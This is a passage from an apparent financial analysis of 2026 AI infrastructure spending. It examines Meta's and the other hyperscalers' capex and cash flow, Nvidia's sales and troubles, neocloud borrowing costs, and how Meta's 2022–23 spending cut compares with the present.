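If Meta cut its orders, the damage would have to spread through several markets before it hurt the whole industry. Nvidia and the memory makers would first lose sales or have to sell the same chips to other customers for less. Cheaper chips, along with any capacity Meta no longer wanted, would push down the rent on AI computing. Neoclouds would then earn less from machines they had bought with borrowed money. Their lenders would charge more interest or stop lending, and companies that depend on those lenders would cut their own orders, further reducing Nvidia's sales.

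A cut by Meta alone would have a fairly small effect at the start of this chain. Cutting a $140 billion budget by 25% would remove $35 billion, including about $21 billion for components. Even if all $21 billion had been going to Nvidia, it would be less than 5% of what Nvidia was earning at an annual rate by October 2026. For the trouble to spread, other large buyers would have to be too close to their own limits to take the chips Meta gave up, or lenders would have to decide that the other companies had the same problem as Meta.

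Meta also rents capacity from its rivals, which ties them together more directly. Amazon (2026) listed Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia among the companies that had recently signed new agreements with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. One company's purchase commitment is part of another's backlog of contracted work. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's October call, put AWS's backlog at $578 billion. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reported a backlog of $677 billion from business customers. If a few large customers couldn't pay, those backlogs would shrink, and the cloud companies would have less reason to order chips.

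### Cash at the four largest buyers

The table covers July to September 2026, in billions of dollars, except where it gives another period.

| | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue (growth from a year earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | None reported |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | – | About 20 (April to June) | 33.2 (48%) |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 30.7 (more than doubled) |
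| Amazon | 75.9 | 168.3 (twelve months) | −42.4 (twelve months) | 46.0 (39%) |

The companies don't count everything the same way. Microsoft's $45.2 billion is its total capex, of which it paid $39.4 billion in cash. Its cloud revenue here is for Azure, the part that rents out computing, and its free cash flow is the figure Axios reported for the previous quarter. Amazon's capex also covers robots and satellites.

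Three of the four were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Meta's shortfall was the smallest of the three, and Amazon's was probably the largest. Amazon's operating cash flow averaged $42 billion a quarter over the twelve months, $34 billion less than its capex in the latest quarter.

The strain showed at Alphabet before it showed at Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow was already minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, when Meta's was still positive at $784 million. Alphabet also turned to shareholders first. It announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion of equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares and bought back no shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn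 profit*). Meta did much the same in the autumn. Several companies seem to have made the same bet and run short of cash at about the same time, rather than Meta's trouble spreading to the others.

Alphabet's free cash flow makes its underlying business look worse than it is. According to the cash flow figures Rijo reported, customers' unpaid bills, inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Inventory alone absorbed $11.0 billion in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet gave no reason in its release, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips and may be stocking up for those sales. If so, it will get the cash back when customers pay, provided they still want the systems.

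Microsoft came closest to spending less than planned. Its cash capex was 14.3% below analysts' expectations, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) gave a forecast of about $170 billion for all of 2026, while analysts in July had expected more than $190 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, explained that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late and that customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply. The company expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

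The plans for the fourth quarter don't suggest a cut anywhere else. To meet its guidance, Alphabet must spend between $63 billion and $73 billion, and Meta at least $49 billion. With Microsoft's $50 billion, the total for the three companies would be at least $162 billion, 23% more than in the third quarter. Amazon kept its plan of $220 billion for the year and told investors to expect significantly more in 2027.

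### Why Microsoft rose and Meta fell on 29 July

When Microsoft and Meta reported on the same evening, both had increased capex enormously, but only Microsoft could show that customers were paying for it. Azure's revenue had grown 43%. Microsoft's net income of $35.8 billion beat the $31.5 billion analysts expected, while Meta's missed expectations by $3.0 billion. Microsoft also had about $20 billion of free cash flow. Axios reported that Microsoft's shares rose 2.4% in after-hours trading and Meta's fell 6.2%.

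Microsoft's shares rose and Meta's did not, although both were about 30% cheaper than usual relative to expected profit. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reports that Microsoft traded at 19 times its expected profit, against a ten-year average of 27, and Meta at 14 times, against an average of 20. It is therefore unlikely that Microsoft's shares rose only because they had already fallen so far that any good news would lift them.

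Cloud revenue alone didn't satisfy investors, though. A week earlier, Alphabet had reported 82% growth at Google Cloud, far more than analysts expected, but its shares fell more than 7% the next day, their biggest drop in over a year. It had also raised its capex guidance to as much as $205 billion and reported its first negative free cash flow since going public in 2004. Jason Lemire, chief investment officer of Bold Wealth Partners, said investors used to think of capex as "the more the better" but now thought "the less the better".

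The sell-off spread well beyond Alphabet. An index of seven large technology companies fell 4.8% that day. The main index of chipmakers, which had doubled in the first half of the year, had lost 17% in July by the time Wittenstein and Vlastelica wrote. Investors may have sold chipmakers, even though Alphabet had just promised to buy more chips, because they doubted that the buyers could keep paying. Lemire also worried that memory makers' profit margins were too high to last. Apple, which had avoided large AI investments, gained 15% in the same weeks.

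October's share price moves fit revenue against forecasts better than they fit the pattern July's results might suggest, that investors wanted both cloud growth and positive free cash flow. Microsoft beat revenue expectations and its shares rose. Meta also beat them, and its shares initially rose even though its free cash flow turned negative. Alphabet came in slightly below expectations, with search revenue up 12% instead of the expected 15%, and Amazon missed and gave a cautious sales outlook, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after hours even though its cloud revenue more than doubled, and Amazon's fell 7% even though AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Four companies in one month can't prove much, but it would be reasonable for investors to tolerate a cash shortfall at a company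 whose older business is growing quickly, since that business has to pay for the data centres until AI does.

### What the suppliers' figures show

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier and $96.2 billion in the previous quarter. Data centre sales made up $107.6 billion of it. Nothing in those totals suggests that buyers had cut their orders.

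Most of the growth came from customers other than the hyperscalers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, divides data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. By subtraction, sales to hyperscale customers rose about 71%, and their share of the total fell from roughly 69% to 56%. Nvidia therefore depends less on Meta and the other hyperscalers and more on neoclouds, which have no advertising or software business to cover losses in a bad year.

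Chip sales are a late indicator because many months pass between a company's decision to build and the delivery of its equipment. Nvidia's October revenue mostly reflects decisions its customers made earlier in the year or before. Sales figures gave little warning of the downturn at the network equipment maker Cisco in 2001. In the quarter to January, its revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier. In the next quarter, revenue dropped 30%, and Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it had ordered for customers who no longer wanted it.

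Forecasts cover a later period, though they come from the seller, Nvidia. It expected $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, down sharply from 20%. Nvidia may have set a target it expects to beat. It also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. That could come from higher memory prices, the launch of a new product or cuts to Nvidia's own prices, and only the price cuts would point to weaker demand.

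Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028 from about 70% to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Management credited rising demand and more support from suppliers. Nvidia has backed this forecast with commitments to its suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. The new total is about 13 times what it cost to make everything Nvidia sold in the October quarter. If customers cancelled their orders, Nvidia would be in Cisco's position on a far larger scale. Memory makers with firm contracts would be affected later than Nvidia, and those without them almost immediately.

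Otto's totals for the sector also rise, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Gerut described them as technology infrastructure spending and did not name the companies they cover, but they probably include more than the four hyperscalers, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Bloomberg's average of analysts' estimates for those four, published in July, was $724 billion for 2026 and nearly $950 billion for 2027. The four companies' own plans in October came to about $730 billion for 2026, roughly $60 billion less than Otto's figure. The gap may reflect spending by other companies or differences in what counts as capex.

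These totals are weak evidence of whether the boom will continue, because analysts base them largely on what companies say. In October, Alphabet's expected capex for 2027 was $300 billion, a quarter of the $1.2 trillion. If Alphabet changed its plans, analysts would quickly revise the total.

### Nvidia's own troubles

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November. Nvidia, the main supplier, had record sales at the time, and the fall had causes other than the cut in orders expected from the chain described above. Huang had stepped down as chief executive. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) then described a reported US investigation into the company's accounts, while it faced questions about its dealings with Megaspeed,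 a Singapore company that US authorities suspected of shipping restricted chips to China.

Those troubles matter to other companies because Nvidia also finances infrastructure built around its chips. Critics had already called this practice circular, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down*. Luke Tilley, chief economist at Wilmington Trust, compared Nvidia to a central bank for AI in 财联社's *什么信号？* (2026), a Chinese market report. If the investigation made Nvidia more cautious about financing customers, some neoclouds might have to order less, whatever Meta did.

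The fear reached the wider market in November. Yardeni (2026), in *Tug-of-War*, wrote that investors had increasingly priced in a bust in AI investment, though he thought the economic facts didn't justify so large a reaction. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.8% over the month, but prices moved sharply in both directions. *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026) reported on 11 November that CoreWeave had risen 24.7% in one day. On 30 November, Morgan Stanley declared the correction over (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street's correction is over*). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December because of doubts about OpenAI's growth.

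By that point technology shares had lost about 9% in a month, while shares in utilities, industrial companies and makers of household goods had kept their gains. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consultancy RSM, said the bubble was deflating rather than bursting, because investors were moving money into other shares and not into cash as they had in 2008. That is less worrying for the economy, but it may not help a company that needs to sell $60 billion of new shares in 2027 very much.

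### Rents and the cost of credit

A glut of AI chips should lower rents before it lowers chip sales. The H100 index fell slightly at the start of July, as Privorotsky noticed. Without a later reading of that index, the evidence for the months since is indirect, but it mostly points to firm prices. Hood said in October that prices for using high-quality models on Microsoft's cloud had been higher than expected. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast.

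Profit margins provide a better check, because lower rents would reduce them. AWS kept about 39% of its revenue as operating income in the third quarter, up from about 35% a year earlier. Google Cloud's margin widened to 36.2%, although investors had worried that it had peaked in the second quarter. Neither figure looks like a sign of falling rents. But both businesses also sell storage, databases and software, and many of their customers signed contracts at older prices. A fall in new rents could therefore take a year or more to reach the margins.

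Borrowing has become dearer more visibly:

- **29 July:** Axios reports that bond investors are showing signs of concern about the size of the technology companies' bets.
- **Late October:** Elon Musk predicts the collapse or merger of many of the 200 or more neoclouds and says lenders have largely stopped backing those without substantial revenue elsewhere, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026).
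- **November:** Meta pays a higher premium over US government bonds than it did in April.
- **By 20 November:** Moody's keeps Nvidia's credit rating at Aa1, its second-highest grade, but lowers the outlook from positive to stable.
- **Early December:** A weak jobs report ends the prospect of a half-point interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve, but a smaller rise remains possible, according to 财联社.

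The hyperscalers can afford higher borrowing costs. Alphabet's $28.7 billion of notes would cost it an extra $287 million a year if the interest rate were one percentage point higher, about 0.2% of its operating cash flow for the year. For a neocloud that borrows most of the cost of its chips, the same increase could make a site unprofitable. On the earlier estimate of $55 billion for a gigawatt, it would add as much as $550 million in the first year, compared with a total cost of about $12 billion.

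Musk's claim, if true, would be the clearest sign that the strain has spread. He has an interest in it, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for tenants and was trying to borrow $40 billion for chips. He said that SpaceX had secured the loan, but Bloomberg reported that the deal had yet to close. Nvidia's sales to the group of customers that includes neoclouds tripled, which suggests that neoclouds could still raise money for most of 2026. But those sales depend partly on loans made months earlier and partly on Nvidia's own financing, so they don't refute him. If a lender stopped making loans in October, that would hardly affect Nvidia's revenue for the month.

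Borrowing costs have risen and investors have become more selective, but so far no hyperscaler has announced a lower budget as a result.

### When Meta did retreat

Meta has cut back under pressure once before. On 26 October 2022 it reported that quarterly revenue had fallen 4% and free cash flow had dropped to $173 million, but it still planned to spend more on data centres and other equipment in 2023. The shares fell by almost a quarter the next day. By early November they were about three-quarters below their September 2021 peak.

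| Date | Meta's capex guidance for 2023 |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $34–39 billion |
| November 2022 | $34–37 billion |
| February 2023 | $30–33 billion |
| July 2023 | $27–30 billion |
| Actual spending | $28.1 billion |

Meta first cut its spending forecast two weeks after issuing it, when it also announced 11,000 layoffs, about 13% of its staff. It made a larger cut in February, when it moved to a cheaper data centre design after cancelling some projects that used the old one. Part of the July cut only delayed spending, because some equipment would arrive in 2024. Meta ultimately spent 23% less than the midpoint of its first forecast and 12% less than in 2022.

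Meta's shares rose 23% on the day after the February announcement, which came with a $40 billion buyback plan, and nearly tripled over 2023. Free cash flow more than doubled, to $43 billion. This is consistent with what the market note that Durden quoted implies for the first company to slow down, although a recovery in advertising also helped.

The rest of the note's prediction failed in 2023, when other companies did not all follow Meta and the sector's spending did not stall. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the rush for AI chips that followed lifted Nvidia's data-centre revenue from $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023 to $10.3 billion in the quarter to July. Meta, one of the largest buyers, had cut its budget by billions, but demand from everyone else was rising so fast that the cut barely affected the suppliers of AI chips. Meta was soon buying heavily again.

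### What is different in 2026

| | Third quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's revenue growth | −4% | 26% |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 34% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | $0.2 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Long-term debt | $9.9 billion | $80.9 billion |
| Purchase commitments | $19.7 billion (June 2023) | $454.5 billion |

Meta's revenue is growing 26%, so it is under much less pressure to cut back than it was in 2022. Cutting back would also be harder now, because Meta can no longer shrink most of its purchase commitments within months just by not signing new ones.

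The other large buyers have also made long-term commitments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. Contracts like these would slow a downturn at first, because buyers would keep paying suppliers and landlords for years after they stopped wanting the capacity. They would also make the downturn last longer, because the hyperscalers would keep receiving unwanted capacity and would rent it out for whatever they could get.

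Hyperscalers could still quickly cut spending on equipment they haven't ordered. About three-quarters of Microsoft's latest capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and a company that stops replacing those saves money within a year or two. A hyperscaler with half-empty buildings would probably cut these purchases first, which would hurt Nvidia and the memory makers more than builders and landlords.

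Other companies would also be less likely to make up for a cut by Meta. When Meta cut back in 2023, its rivals were generating plenty of cash and had hardly begun to buy AI chips. In the autumn of 2026 all four companies were already buying at a record pace, and Alphabet and Amazon were short of cash too. In 2022 Meta could also have freed up cash at any time by stopping its share buybacks, which came to about $28 billion that year, but by 2026 it no longer had that option.
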